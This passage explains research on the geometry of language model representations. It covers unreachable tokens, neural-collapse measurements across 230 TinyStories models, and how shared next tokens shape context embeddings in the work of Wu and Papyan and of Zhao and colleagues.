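with every entry of h between −100 and 100. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that software can solve exactly or prove impossible. Running it for every token would take too long, so they first try a quick search. It starts at h = w_t, finds the token with the highest logit there, and reflects h across the boundary between that token and t. It repeats this until t wins or the search gives up. Only the tokens that remain go to the linear program.

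They tested 150 public models. None of the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had an unreachable token. Thirteen of the 143 translation models did, all from one family of models with 512 dimensions. Nearly all of these tokens were single characters or garbled text, and only two were recognisable word stems. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more transformer language models and found no unreachable tokens. Unreachable tokens were therefore rare in the models tested, all from 2023 or earlier. They are probably rarer still in wider models, because the number of words inside the hull fell as Demeter and colleagues widened their models.

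The rank limit still affects every model that has fewer dimensions than tokens, even if each token can come first somewhere.

### Which conditions fail in language modelling

The image-classification results assume four conditions that language models don't meet: at most d + 1 classes, equal class sizes, one correct label per input, and training that continues long after the last training error. Wu and Papyan check these conditions on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by AI models.

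Token counts are very uneven, with an average of about 16,000 examples per token and a standard deviation of over 32,000. Unequal class sizes distort the geometry even when there are enough dimensions, because the templates of rare classes move closer together.

The same context can also have several correct continuations. More than half of the training sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in about three quarters of those. The activation at "time" is the same whichever token comes next, so it belongs to the clusters of the comma and of the other tokens that can follow, and these clusters can't all shrink to separate points.

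Errors on the training data therefore never disappear, and most language models see their text only a few times anyway. The translation model of Müller and colleagues predicted the next token correctly only about 80% of the time on its training set. Their template-plane plots of this model show misclassified tokens in both the training and validation panels, but the clusters otherwise look much like those of the image networks.

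The plots remain usable with a large vocabulary. If the templates pointed in random directions in 512 dimensions, a template outside the chosen three would typically land about 0.06 from the centre of the plot, while the chosen three would land 0.82 from it. The centre is therefore as ambiguous as in a simplex plot. But real vocabularies contain near-synonyms, whose templates may land much further out.

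### Collapse measured across 230 language models

Wu and Papyan trained 230 transformer language models on TinyStories, with 29,233 tokens as classes. The models had 64 to 1,024 dimensions, 1 to 12 layers and between 3.4 million and 205 million parameters. They trained each model for 1, 3 or 10 passes through the data. To measure collapse, they treated all contexts with the same next token as one class.

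They also trained 21 two-layer networks with 768 dimensions, changing only the random seed. Comparing these networks tests whether collapse correlates with lower validation loss when model size and training length are fixed.

| Measure | Trend in larger, longer-trained models | R² with validation loss, 21 copies | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-class variation | Falls | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal lengths of class means | More equal | 0.03 | 0.49 |
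| Equal angles between class means | Less equal | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Even spread of class means over a sphere | More even | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Alignment of templates with class means | No clear trend | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Evenness of that alignment across tokens | More even | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Agreement between highest logit and nearest mean | Rises | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

(The R² here is the share of the variation in validation loss that the measure accounts for, not class separation.)

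The models moved towards collapse in only some respects. The average cosine between class means fell to about 0.001, close to the simplex value of −0.00003. But the cosines became more uneven, so a few pairs of tokens probably remained close together. The templates did not line up with the class means, even in large models.

Wu and Papyan take V, the variance measure for pairs of classes, and divide it again by the squared distance between the class means. This gives more weight to pairs that are hard to tell apart, but it also makes the result depend on scale. Multiplying every activation by 10 leaves V unchanged but divides their measure by 100. They also report that the class means get longer with width and training, so some of the measured fall in within-class variation may only reflect growth in scale.

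With seven tests, a cautious threshold for each p-value is 0.05/7, or about 0.007. The p-values for even spread, alignment and agreement fall below it, but the one for within-class variation doesn't. All 21 copies were small and trained for one pass through the data. A correlation also can't show that better geometry causes lower loss.

### How shared next tokens draw contexts together

Sorting contexts by the token that came next may be the wrong test, because cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, treat each distinct context as one example whose target is the distribution of the tokens that follow it in the training data. They then apply the unconstrained features model and let the penalties shrink to zero.

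The logits have one part that settles and one that keeps growing. Suppose "hot" follows "the soup was" 90% of the time and "cold" 10%, while each follows "the coffee was" 50% of the time. The logit differences between tokens that occur settle at finite values, here log 9 = 2.2 after "the soup was" and 0 after "the coffee was". Tokens that never occur have a target probability of zero, so their logits keep falling relative to the others. This growing gap eventually dominates, and it depends only on which tokens can follow, not on how often they do. The activations for the two contexts therefore end up pointing in the same direction, although the probabilities still differ.

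Computing this geometry exactly takes a lot of computation, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it. They make a table with one column per context and one row per token, put a 1 wherever the token follows the context and a 0 elsewhere, and subtract each column's average from its entries. The dot products between the columns approximate those between the activations. With 10 tokens and two possible next tokens per context, the cosine between two contexts is 1 if they share both next tokens, 0.375 if they share one, and −0.25 if they share none. If every context has only one next token, the cosine between contexts with different next tokens is −1/(K − 1), as in the regular simplex.

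Zhao and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 128 dimensions and 104 tokens almost to the lowest possible loss, and it matched the predicted pattern. The training data had only about 400 distinct contexts.

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) examines what the main directions of this table mean. It uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a table into independent patterns ordered by size. In a small data set of sentences such as "the organism that grows roots is", the largest pattern separated plants from animals and the next largest separated mammals from other animals. The data had no "plant" or "mammal" labels, so the grouping comes only from which words share contexts. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also argue that training picks up the larger patterns first, though the formula behind this applies to squared loss.

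This gives language models a source of resemblance that one-label image classification lacks, but two assumptions limit it. Both studies need at least as many dimensions as tokens, and language models usually have fewer. The theory also needs different contexts to share next tokens, which happens mainly when contexts repeat. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao and colleagues point out that nearly every long context in training text is unique and so has a single next token. Under the theory, contexts with different next tokens would then all be equally far apart. Any further resemblance must come from how the network processes similar inputs, and in their toy languages this resemblance faded with long training.
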